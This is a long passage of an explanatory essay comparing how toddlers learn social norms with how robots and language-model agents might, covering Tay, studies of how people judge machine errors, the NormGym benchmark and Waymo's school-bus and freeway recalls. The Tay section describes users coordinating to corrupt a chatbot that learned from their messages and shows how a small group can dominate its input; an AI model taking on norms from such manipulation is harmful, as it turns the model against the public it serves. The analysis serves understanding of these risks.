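Mothers were firmest about harm to others, although the dangers they stopped could have caused worse injuries. Dahl suggests that this firmness helps children work out which rules are negotiable. A child whose mother sometimes gives in about the sofa cushions but almost never about biting has evidence of how much each rule matters. Malle and colleagues want a robot to estimate the same thing. The toddlers' behaviour fits Dahl's account, since they obeyed more readily and protested less when they had hurt somebody.

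Breaches of the arbitrary conventions that interest robot designers made up only 2% of the cases, or roughly one every four or five hours, and Dahl left them out of the analysis. Judith Smetana had compared such breaches with moral transgressions in the 1980s, in research that included observations at home. In her studies, as in Dahl's, mothers explained why hurting someone was wrong by pointing to the victim, but a breach of convention has no victim to point to.

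This makes conventions harder to recognise. In an experiment that Dahl describes, preschoolers saw an unfamiliar action and heard an adult forbid it. If the action had hurt a puppet, they considered it morally wrong. If it had only made a box produce a sound, they thought it broke a convention or no rule at all. The thousands of corrections a toddler receives are therefore mostly about things like stairs, spills and how to treat siblings. For customs such as taking off one's shoes, the child may get about one correction a day and has to learn much of the rest by watching.

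Frequent correction is not universal either. Dahl cites Jean Briggs, an anthropologist who observed Inuit families and found that they rarely corrected very young children explicitly. These children could still stay and watch. Nobody sends the American or the Inuit toddlers away for getting things wrong.

Dahl's figures give a rough idea of how much a child would lose otherwise. The observers recorded one act of harm for every hour and a half of filming. If families had removed each toddler after the first bite or kick, the average child would have received about 14 other corrections before leaving. (The average conceals large differences, as five of the 26 children did nothing harmful during the visits.)

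Lawmakers make allowances for much older children. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, in *General comment No. 24 (2019) on children's rights*, recommends a minimum age of criminal responsibility of at least 14, with no exceptions for serious offences. It praises countries that set the age at 15 or 16 and urges all countries never to lower theirs. The committee recommends helping children below the minimum age within their families and communities wherever possible, and keeping most cases involving older children under 18 out of court.

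The committee gives two reasons. Children of 12 or 13 are less to blame because they are still developing the capacity for abstract reasoning. Contact with the criminal justice system also harms children and makes them less likely to become responsible adults. The second reason is about what the child can still learn. This matters because the child will be a member of the community for decades, whatever happens, whereas a company can replace a chatbot it is unhappy with.

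### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* describes Tay as a program that imitated the conversational style of a 19-year-old woman and used people's replies to refine how it talked. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the claim on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets".

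Within hours, Tay was repeating inflammatory remarks about race and politics and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft shut it down after sixteen hours, and by then users had turned it into a Holocaust denier, write Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) in *How Humans Judge Machines*. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users. Peter Lee, its head of research, apologised that Friday and said Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* reports that it came back by accident five days later, during testing, posted about drugs and went offline again.

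Some of what Tay posted is poor evidence of learning, since a program can repeat a stranger's words without learning anything. The remarks it produced itself are better evidence that it had picked up its users' way of talking. But those users were the people who chose to talk to it, and most of the public rejected their conduct. The public's outrage was a genuine and clear sanction, but it reached Microsoft, which removed Tay, so the program had no chance to adjust.

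Microsoft's engineers could still use the record of Tay's sixteen hours to build a better chatbot, whereas one toddler's mistakes cannot train the next. For some purposes, reusing the record may make up for the lessons Tay lost. But the new chatbot would learn from examples that engineers had selected, while a child learns from people who react to what it has just done.

Tay's surroundings may have mattered as much as its design. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* compares it with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that Microsoft had released in China in 2014. Millions of young people exchanged messages with XiaoIce, often when they were lonely or had lost a job, and some journalists called it the kinder of the two. The comparison is weak evidence at best, because the chatbots differed in language, country and platform. Anyone who got Tay to say something appalling also had an audience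 for it on Twitter.

### How people judge a machine's mistakes

A spokesperson who posted what Tay posted would also have lost their job, so the case does not show that people judge machines more harshly than humans. Hidalgo and colleagues tested whether people do by asking 5,904 Americans to read short stories and judge how wrong an action was. They randomly assigned participants to stories in which either a person or a machine did the same thing. In one story, an excavator accidentally digs up a grave.

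They summarise the results in the principle that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. In their statistical model, a person's action seems more wrong as the product of harm and intention increases, so an accident counts for little even if the harm is serious. A machine's action seems more wrong mainly as the harm increases. In the Scientific American article *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo gives this as the reason people are less forgiving of machines in accidents.

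Most people excuse a toddler who knocks over a hot drink by accident, but they will judge a robot that does the same by the burn it causes. Most of a beginner's mistakes are accidents, so this difference would affect machines most while they are still learning.

Participants judged humans more harshly than machines for unfair decisions, plagiarism and the improper use of a national flag. Rules about flags resemble the conventions that newcomers have to learn, so people may be more lenient with a robot when it breaks a custom than when it hurts someone. All the results described here come from written stories, though, and none compares a machine with a small child.

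Other research is divided. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) notes that in many studies, mostly of hypothetical scenarios, people blamed machines less than they blamed humans for moral transgressions, while in several others they blamed both equally. Some results are also fragile. When Hidalgo and colleagues put the dilemma described earlier, about sacrificing one person to save several, to 200 new participants, they found only a slight difference between robot and human, which was not statistically significant.

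Willingness to let a machine try again may also be a better measure than blame, because the machine's further lessons depend on it. People can give up on a machine without blaming it, just as they throw out a leaking kettle.

### Second and third chances

People's patience with a robot's mistakes seems to run out quickly. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked on construction-style tasks with a robot that failed by design and then apologised. After one failure, 90% were willing to let it try again, but only 63% were after a second. A toddler in Dahl's study would have committed a second transgression in about twelve minutes.

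Apologies and explanations help only up to a point. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot violated people's trust three times. No apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored it. *When Robots Say No* (2025) suggests, more hopefully, that the violations in this experiment may have come too close together for trust to recover.

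The pattern of a robot's failures also affects how people judge it. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved six puzzles with a robot arm that failed in three of them. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or closed its gripper too loosely to pick a piece up. For some participants it failed the same way each time, and for others in three different ways. Repeating one failure reduced trust in the robot, and how intelligent it seemed, less than failing in different ways did.

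These were technical faults, but if the same holds for norms, a robot that learns quickly may seem generally unreliable because each of its mistakes is new. If it threw away a letter on Monday, interrupted a phone call on Tuesday and walked in on a guest on Wednesday, the family may not notice that it has stopped throwing away letters.

Breaking a norm can damage people's trust in a robot more than a fault does. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite research on moving robots in which people lost more trust when a robot came too close to them than when it stopped abruptly or turned a corner badly. *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which robots broke different norms. People who had met a robot that cheated or insulted them still felt bad about it afterwards, while those who heard a robot curse were amused.

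There is also evidence that people are quite tolerant of robots' mistakes. Live Science's *How Do You Make a Likable Robot?* describes a 2017 experiment in which a robot made mistakes with 21 people, such as interrupting them and telling them to throw Lego bricks on the floor. Participants liked the faulty robot more than a flawless one. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), participants were less forgiving of robots than of humans, but most trusted the robot at least as much after seeing it make errors as they had before. Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite a study in which people's trust in a small humanoid robot grew over several sessions even though its error rate stayed the same.

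The studies differ in the consequences of the mistakes and in how long people knew the robot. An interruption in a laboratory is harmless and a little funny. People who meet a robot several times learn what to expect from it, as parents do with a child, but someone who has worked with it for half an hour has little other experience of it to weigh against two failures. Early mistakes therefore do the most harm to a robot's prospects, and a robot that learns by being corrected will make most of its mistakes early.

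### Whether it helps to call the robot a learner

Designers might try to give the robot more time to learn by presenting it as a beginner, since people who have agreed to teach treat a mistake as a reason to explain again. *How Robot Errors Impact Children's Teaching and Learning* gives some support for this. Children who taught a robot to classify things came up with more ways of teaching when it made mistakes than when it made none.

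But every robot in that experiment was a pupil, so the experiment does not show what effect the label had, and the robots' mistakes were classification errors, which offend nobody. A better test would have the same robot break the same household rule in front of two groups, and tell only one of them beforehand that the robot was still learning. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.

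The evidence for acknowledging a mistake is stronger. In Tabatabaei and colleagues' study, participants consistently rated the robot higher when it admitted a failure, even if it said only that something might have gone wrong and apologised for any trouble. A robot that notices a frown could do this before it knows which rule it has broken. But it should be careful about promising to improve, because in another study that Tabatabaei and colleagues cite, a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing.

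Microsoft had openly presented Tay as a learner, but this did not make people more lenient when it denied the Holocaust. The label may even have done harm, because users learned from it that what they typed would change the program. Some people try to see what they can get a learner to say instead of teaching it patiently.

### Good teachers and bad ones

Malle and colleagues mention Tay and accept that some people will try to corrupt a robot, but they reply that children face the same problem. They argue that communities must make up for the failings of some teachers, and that people must find ways to correct the mistakes of individual robots.

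This is true for most children. If an uncle teaches a toddler to swear at Christmas, he is only there for a couple of days, and the parents have the rest of the year to correct it. The child also knows the parents from the uncle and depends on the parents for nearly everything. Dahl points out that children also have evidence about hurting people that no teacher controls, because they see the victim's distress and have been hurt themselves.

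Tay had none of these protections. A few people can dominate a program that learns from its users' messages. Suppose 1,000 people talk to a chatbot, of whom 950 are friendly and send two messages each, while the other 50 coordinate and send 100 each. Those 50 are 5% of the users but send 5,000 of the 6,900 messages, or 72%. Giving each person equal weight would reduce their influence to 5%, but the program would have to tell users apart, and on a public website one person can open many accounts.

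The reply therefore depends on teachers whom the learner can tell apart, who stay around and who have time to undo the damage. A household robot could have such teachers. It might live with the same four people for years and learn that the youngest makes it bark at visitors as a joke. It would lose this advantage if corrections from other homes also changed its behaviour, because strangers would then be teaching it too. A chatbot open to everyone lacks the advantage from the start. The reply also fails for some children, because in a violent home the worst teachers may be the ones who stay, and the child needs relatives, schools or neighbours to step in.

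Tay also shows why both a learner and the people correcting it need time. Many people were ready to tell Tay it was wrong, but by then Microsoft had good reason to take it offline. The starting set of norms that Malle and colleagues recommend would help here, because a fixed rule against denying the Holocaust would hold no matter how many users repeated the denial.

### Corrections without the damage

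Malle and colleagues do not want a robot to "experiment" on the people around it, even when it has good teachers. They suggest that it could learn by trial and error in virtual or game-like worlds, but think building those worlds may be as hard as giving the robot the norms directly. NormGym, described earlier, avoids this difficulty by using invented norms. A robot could practise reading sanctions there, but it would not learn the rules of any real household.

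The observations of toddlers suggest a less risky way for a robot to get corrections in a real home. In more than 90% of the dangerous and inconvenient cases combined, the mother stepped in before the child completed the act, because she could see what was coming. A robot could make its intentions just as visible by moving slowly towards an object or saying what it is about to do. The user taught Baxter about ownership this way, by stopping it before the red object reached the trash. This works less well for quick acts. A third of the toddlers' harmful acts had already happened by the time the mother reacted, and a spoken insult is just as hard to stop in time.

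In *From social interaction to ethical AI*, Rolf, Crook and Steil (2018) propose making people's reactions central to how a machine learns. Designers would give the machine social rewards, so that approval and disapproval shape what it does, and combine these with something like needs, from which it could form its own goals. They consider plain reinforcement learning too limited for this. According to the University of Oxford's summary of a talk on the same proposal, also titled *From social interaction to ethical AI*, nobody can vet a machine in the usual way if it keeps changing after release. Such a machine would have to respond to social feedback and aim for behaviour that people find acceptable, rather than for an ethical ideal they disagree on.

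A machine like this could keep improving in a home where the same people approve and disapprove every day. In public, its designers would first have to decide whose approval counts. The users who coordinated to corrupt Tay were also giving it social feedback, and they approved of what it said.

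## Giving up a wrong rule: children over years, language-model agents over 200 steps

Daily approval and disapproval help a learner only if it changes its rules in response. A machine that infers rules as readily as the three-year-olds did with the snail shell will sometimes infer false ones, which matter more the longer it keeps them.

Children have years to drop false norms, while researchers have followed language-model agents in a similar position for only 200 steps. The agents had much clearer evidence than a child usually gets, but they made little use of a large part of it.

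### From Piaget's marbles to Turiel's bathing suits

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget questioned children about the game of marbles for a book he published in 1932. *Children's Awareness of Authority to Change Rules in Various Social Contexts* (Zhao and Kushnir, 2016) describes his account, in which young children see rules as eternal and unchangeable. Only at about ten do they understand that players can change a rule by mutual agreement. According to Centre Jean Piaget's *Le jugement moral chez l'enfant*, Piaget linked this development to two kinds of respect: one-sided respect, which involves coercion, and mutual respect, which grows between children who cooperate as equals.

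In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Piaget writes that classmates of seven and eight who played together constantly gave contradictory accounts of the rules when he questioned them separately. Classmates between 10 and 12 agreed on the rules and their possible variations. Younger children could therefore believe that the rules were unalterable without agreeing on what they were. Some older children also resisted changing the rules. The education website MoralEdK12 quotes ten-year-old Ben, who rejected a newly invented marble rule because "a fair rule is one that is in the game".

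Later research counts more directly against the idea that young children treat all rules as fixed. The psychologist Elliot Turiel distinguished moral rules, which protect people's welfare and fair treatment, from conventional rules, which a group sets arbitrarily. Preschoolers already judge a breach of convention as less serious than a moral breach, and they think whether it is wrong depends more on the setting and on whether there is a rule against it.

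Preschoolers also accept that someone with the right authority can change a convention, according to research reviewed in *Children's Developing Understanding of the Conventionality of Rules* (Hardecker, Schmidt and Tomasello, 2017). If a teacher allows bathing suits in kindergarten, children see nothing wrong with wearing one. But they do not think anyone can change a moral rule this way.

When young children explain a convention, they mostly cite the rule itself. In *The reasons young children give to peers when explaining their judgments* (2018), pairs of three- and five-year-olds decided whom to punish for acts such as putting a yellow toy in a green box. They usually justified their decisions by saying that yellow toys had to go in the yellow box. A child who has no deeper reason for a rule may find it easier to accept a different one.

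### Rules by agreement

Three-year-olds have some idea that agreement can create a rule. In *Young Children Understand the Role of Agreement in Establishing Arbitrary Norms*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and colleagues (2016) tested 64 of them, each with four hand puppets. One puppet proposed a rule for a game, for example that a toy ladybird could sleep in one box but not in another, and two more puppets agreed. The fourth either agreed too, argued for the opposite rule, slept through the discussion or said it would not take part. It then put the ladybird in the forbidden box.

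Each child saw four such games. On average, children who had heard the fourth puppet agree protested in 0.94 of the games that it was breaking the rule, compared with 0.13 to 0.19 in the other versions. When the puppet had argued against the rule, children may have thought the rule did not apply to it, or that no rule existed.

Schmidt and colleagues had eight puppets and the child support a rule while one puppet opposed it. The 32 children never protested by citing the rule when the opponent broke it, and did so in an average of only 0.44 games when a supporter broke it. The difference was not significant, and Schmidt and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds see no rule unless everybody agrees. With only 16 children per group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

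When nobody objected to the adult's way of using the snail shell, children of about the same age treated it as binding. Here, one open disagreement seems to have stopped most children from enforcing a rule that nine others supported. Three-year-olds may therefore infer norms quickly but still respond to signs that a norm is not shared.

### Who may change a rule, and for what reason

Hardecker and colleagues studied how older children respond when somebody wants to change a rule. They gave groups of three children a box of ropes, wooden cubes and marbles. Half the groups invented a game. The others tried to work out how "the game" went until an adult came back and taught them a game that another group had invented, so both halves had the same rules but from different sources.

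A puppet later broke a rule and then suggested several changes. Children objected to the violation about as often whether they had invented the rule or learned it from the adult. Five-year-olds were more willing to change their own rules than the adult's, averaging 1.28 and 0.29 on a scale from −2 (inflexible) to 2 (flexible). Seven-year-olds were about equally willing to change either, averaging 0.66 for their own rules and 0.64 for the adult's.

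The seven-year-olds were stricter than the five-year-olds about rules they had made themselves, and the increase from 0.29 to 0.64 for the adult's rules was not significant, so children did not simply become more flexible with age. The answers to the separate questions hint at another kind of development. The table shows the share of children who clearly accepted each change to a game that an adult had taught them.

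| Proposed change | Five-year-olds | Seven-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping an object on the floor twice before playing | 45.5% | 66.7% |
| Changing the goal of the game | 41.5% | 28.8% |
| Changing the goal because other children want to play differently | 46.3% | 50.9% |
| Playing with the feet because of broken arms | 45.5% | 75.0% |

Five-year-olds gave much the same answers to all four questions, while seven-year-olds were far more willing to accommodate a player with broken arms than to change the goal of the game for no reason. The researchers averaged the answers across questions and did not test this pattern. If it is real, older children are better at recognising which changes have a good reason.

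Children also consider who wants to change a rule. Zhao and Kushnir (2016) showed 69 children aged 4 to 7 videos of other children playing a sorting game. If one child had made up the rule, 77% of participants said that child could change it, but only 36% said a playmate could. If the playmates had agreed on the rule together, 75% said any of them could change it. If a mother had set the rule, 87% said she could change it, and fewer than 40% said a child could.

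The older of these children were less likely to let an individual change a rule the group had agreed on. Zhao and Kushnir (2018) found the same age difference in *Young children consider individual authority and collective agreement*, but it disappeared when they made it clearer how the group had reached its decision. The younger children may therefore have needed more information about the agreement rather than a more mature idea of rules. Chinese children gave similar answers about games in *Children consider who and what when reasoning about rule changes*, although they more often thought the child of the adult who made a rule could also change it.

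These experiments tested whether children accept a change that somebody openly proposes, not whether a child gives up a false norm that it inferred by itself. An experiment that Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) describe comes closer. Children who already had their own way of getting a reward out of a device switched to another method more often if several people used that method than if only one person did. They switched after watching others, without anybody punishing them first. Language-model agents have much more trouble changing their behavior this way.

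### Two hundred steps in a café with a hidden norm

Li and colleagues built NormGym, the simulated world described earlier, to measure whether an agent can learn a norm it could not have known beforehand. They wrote 50 arbitrary norms, which govern where agents may go (such as which door to use), how they move (such as pausing after every second step), the shape of a queue, or who may use which seats. The newcomer first spends 200 steps in a café with five to nine other agents, all running fixed programs. One of them does not know the norm, so the newcomer may see another agent break it.

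At each step, the newcomer moves or waits, then writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. Its last statement becomes its fixed belief for the tests. It then takes three tests in the café and three in an unfamiliar place, such as a library or a pharmacy. In every test, the shortest route breaks the norm, so an agent that walks straight to its goal fails. Joint success means reaching both goals without any violations.

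| | Joint success, café | Joint success, new place | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when Li and colleagues told it the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm rather than obeying it. Both leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did nearly as well in a new place as in the café, which suggests that when they found a norm, they had learned more than a safe route through one room. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.7% of tests about queues, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on norms about sharing seats and space. Four small open models had overall success rates of at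 most 4%.

The human score of 88.0% does not establish that people are better at this than Claude Opus 5, because it counts only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, which gave about four attempts per norm. Li and colleagues kept only the best because they wanted to check that people could solve the tasks, and at least one person succeeded on 22 of the 25. An average person may have done much worse. If everyone had a 41% chance of success on every norm, four attempts would produce at least one success 88% of the time.

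Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since these tests, so the scores may understate what the best current models can do. The way the models failed is more informative than the scores, because it shows which evidence a newer model would also have to learn to use.

### A ban that the agent never tests

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate every belief the agents wrote down, on a scale from 1 for an unrelated rule to 7 for the right one. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then hardly at all. These models kept breaking the norm for the remaining 150 steps, so they were still receiving evidence that something was wrong. Beliefs improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after it saw somebody else sanctioned, and barely at all after it saw others act without being sanctioned.

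In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from a different social group. It kept this rule from step 40 to step 96, even though other agents made 173 such moves in that time and none of them received a red X. It dropped the rule only after it received a red X itself.

Poor memory does not fully explain this. The newcomer's record covers only the last ten steps, plus a few earlier ones that led to sanctions, but at about three moves per step (173 in 56 steps), it would have contained roughly 30 counterexamples at any time. The format may have mattered, because the prompts described the newcomer's own sanctions in words but showed other agents' sanctions as marks in a picture. To find counterexamples, the model also had to compare positions between steps and notice that no mark had appeared.

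The 173 moves were better evidence against the false rule than any sanction could have been. A sanction can reveal a ban that the learner has missed, but only an unpunished violation can show that a ban the learner already believes in is false. NormGym sanctions every real violation, so an agent that knew this could have dropped the rule after one such move.

An agent that obeys a false ban will never commit the violation that would show the ban is false. If it also learns mainly from its own experience, it could keep the ban indefinitely. This may help explain why Claude Opus 5 ended up with so many false norms. Avoiding areas it wrongly thought were forbidden did it little harm and gave it no information about whether they really were.

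Outside NormGym, people let many violations pass, so each unpunished act is weaker evidence that a rule is false. Suppose people react to one in ten real violations. The chance that 173 violations would draw no reaction is then about one in 80 million, so there is still no reasonable doubt that the rule is false. If they react to only one in a hundred, the chance is 18%, and the same 173 moves are very weak evidence. A robot in a polite household would therefore need to know how often people object before it could learn anything from their silence.

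Most of the adults who tried NormGym said they had relied on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes. These are only self-reports, but toddlers probably learn many conventions the same way, since mothers in Dahl's home visits seldom corrected them about conventions.

### What more training changed

Li and colleagues tried to teach the missing skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They used 33 of the norms for training and kept 17 for testing. Some versions practised choosing permitted moves, some practised judging whether another agent's move broke the norm, and some did both. Training on both raised joint success on the new norms from 0% to 13.7%.

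Practice in judging other agents' moves raised accuracy on that task from 53.4%, close to guessing, to 79.9%. But the model that practised only this still had 0% joint success in the full test. Even in the best version, beliefs barely changed after other agents' actions or sanctions. A model can therefore learn to recognise a violation when asked about it without using that ability to correct its own idea of the norm. The experiment used a small model and only 200 rounds of updates, so it does not rule out training as a remedy.

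Li and colleagues also tested a different kind of program, training a fresh one for each norm by trial and error for a million steps. Without penalties, the simpler of two designs reached all its goals in the café and had 6.7% joint success. When they added penalties for violations and collisions, its task success fell to 10.7%, while joint success rose only to 8.0%. It waited in more than half of its steps, and in about a fifth of the tests it did nothing else. Waiting avoided most penalties, but it also prevented the program from discovering what was allowed, because it had no way to find the rule except by trying things.

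### How a child revises, and what a machine could do instead

As children grow up, they gain new ways of thinking that they can apply to old rules. A seven-year-old who has learned to ask whether a change has a good reason can ask this about a rule learned at four. Something similar could happen when a company replaces a robot's language model with a better one, which could then reassess the robot's stored rules. But the robot would need to have stored the original evidence beside each rule, because "Stay out of the study" looks equally valid whether somebody once shouted at the robot for entering or the robot merely noticed that nobody went in.

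Children also revise rules by arguing with one another. All 20 groups of five-year-olds who invented a game in Hardecker and colleagues' study negotiated over it, and in 16 groups a child explicitly asked the others to agree. A child who states a false rule aloud is likely to be told it is wrong. The newcomer in NormGym wrote down its belief at every step, but nobody in the café could read it or reply.

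A household robot could easily do better by asking about its rules. If it said, "I have been staying out of the study. Should I keep doing that?", one answer could remove a ban it might otherwise have obeyed for years. Asking about every rule would be tiresome, so the robot should start with those that have the least evidence behind them and interfere with its work most often.

A child's role also changes, as when a girl follows her mother's rules at breakfast, agrees on new ones with friends in the afternoon and teaches them to her little brother in the evening. Helping to make rules seems to affect how children see them, since the five-year-olds who had invented a game were much more willing to change it than those who had learned the same game from an adult. Hardecker and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from helping to invent the game or from knowing how its rules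 arose.

Few families would want a robot to make household rules, but it can easily keep a record of who made them. With such a record, Tan's robot would have had a reason to check with the first user before accepting a second person's claim to the same object.

Robots have one advantage over children when their rules are kept in a written list, because someone can delete a wrong rule and the robot will stop following it at once. A child who has learned to fear the neighbour's dog cannot forget this on request. But a good rule can be deleted just as quickly, so if a robot lets anyone edit its rules, a visitor can remove in a minute what the family taught it over months.

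Turiel distinguished moral rules from conventions, which a group can change by agreement. A robot should therefore be willing to drop a rule about which chairs to use when the people in charge of the chairs say so, but it should not accept that hitting someone is fine because several people say it is. Who asks for the change also matters. In Zhao and Kushnir's 2016 study, 65% of children said that a pupil could not simply change a school rule about lunch chairs, and 74% said that a child could not change the rule about sharing with siblings. The gap might have been wider if a teacher had asked for both changes.

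### Rules that were right once

A robot needs to revise its rules even if it never infers a false norm, because true ones expire. Suppose a family teaches its robot not to vacuum in the afternoon while the baby sleeps. Two years later, the child no longer naps, but nobody thinks to tell the robot. The robot still leaves the afternoons free, so nobody has a reason to react, and the robot cannot distinguish the old ban from one that is still in force.

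A new rule is easier to notice than the end of an old one. If the family starts working from home and wants quiet in the mornings, somebody will complain the first time the robot vacuums at ten. A robot that learns only from complaints will pick up new bans and keep the old ones, so over the years it will treat fewer and fewer actions as allowed.

Lowering the robot's confidence in old rules would counteract this. If one household rule in five lapses each year, a rule that the robot last confirmed three years ago has about a 51% chance of still applying (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so it makes sense for the robot to ask. How fast confidence falls should depend on the kind of rule, since a rule about naps will expire long before a rule against hitting people. If confidence in both fell at the same rate, the robot would eventually become unsure whether hitting people is allowed.

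NormGym cannot test any of this, because its norms stay the same throughout. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with sanctions always being public and immediate. A useful extension would remove the norm halfway through the 200 steps and measure how long the newcomer keeps obeying it. The results so far suggest that this could be a long time, because the other agents would reveal the change by doing what used to be forbidden, and the models learned least from unpunished behaviour.

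Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024) observe in *SONAR* that most research on reasoning about norms leaves out how to revise them, even though social norms keep changing, and they describe revision as an open challenge. Their system lets a robot adjust what a norm means while it is dealing with people. It can work with vague terms, such as an "adequate" distance from somebody in a conversation. Two metres might count as a medium distance to a degree of 0.7 and as a short one to a degree of 0.5, and the system can shift these values to suit the society it is in. In computer simulations, it learned suitable behaviour for different societies from a fairly small amount of data.

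This kind of adjustment suits a norm that people still hold but apply differently, such as how close to stand. The nap-time rule needs another kind of revision, because the family has not changed what "afternoon" or "quiet" means. Somebody has to remove the rule, or the robot has to find out that the rule no longer serves a purpose. The robot could do this by noticing that the child is at school all afternoon, but only if it had stored the reason for the rule as well as the hours.

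## Waymo's school-bus and road-closure failures: what a wrong rule costs when every robot has it

A robot that keeps an outdated nap-time rule inconveniences one family, but if a company installs that rule in every robot it sells, the mistake appears in every customer's home at once, including homes that never had a baby. Children cannot spread a mistake this way. A three-year-old who learns a wrong rule about how to push snail shells may persuade a friend or two, but not every child in the city overnight.

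Driverless taxis provide a detailed public record of what happens when many machines share a fault. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs thousands of them in American cities on common software. Its failures show what happens when a fleet applies ordinary driving rules in a situation that calls for an exception, which a robot that learns norms quickly is also likely to do. They are not evidence about how well one-shot learning works, because these cars did not learn norms from one demonstration. Waymo's driving system had covered 100 million miles by July 2025.

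### Cars that stopped for the school bus and then drove on

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its stop arm out. In 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus while children were getting off. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the regulator thought similar incidents had very likely happened before. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need about 167 years to cover that distance, so a situation that most drivers never meet can come up in a fleet every week.

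Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. Software dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

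Making way for a bus is a good rule in ordinary traffic, but another rule should override it once the bus extends its stop arm. The priority-vehicle rule had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The trouble came from combining it with a new way of making predictions, so an engineer who checked the rule alone would have found nothing wrong with it.

The first incident that Waymo traced to this fault happened on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It filed a formal recall in December, although no car had to go to a garage. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

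In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), lawyers for the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets for about four hours every morning and four every afternoon.

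Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Waymo installed the main fix between 5 and 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. That cannot explain the later violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which are listed in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

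### A question with the wrong answer

The January case had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

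Six vehicles passed the bus during that stop, and five of them were ordinary passenger vehicles. Four had already gone by when the assistant answered, so a car that learned norms only by watching other drivers might well have concluded that passing was acceptable. It would also have heard a person in authority confirm the mistake. The evidence against passing came from the law, the bus's signals, and cameras on the bus that let the police send a citation afterwards.

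It is still unclear whether the software fix was adequate. In November 2026, NHTSA began a formal review covering 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

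Human drivers often break the same law. Austin's school police had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing buses by January, 24 of them for Waymo's cars. Assistant Chief Travis Pickford told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. This suggests that people learn from a single sanction while the fleet did not, but the comparison is rough because many drivers may go months without meeting another stopped bus, and would have no second citation even if they had learned nothing. It would be fairer to compare Waymo's cars with other drivers on violations per stopped bus encountered.

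### Closed lanes and police signals

A second group of failures happened on freeways. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones.

The problem returned on 5 November, when three cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" to public safety from repeated incursions into zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo also stopped using freeways outside California, in Phoenix, Miami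 and Austin, which were three of the five areas where it had allowed freeway driving (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Its cars kept running on city streets.

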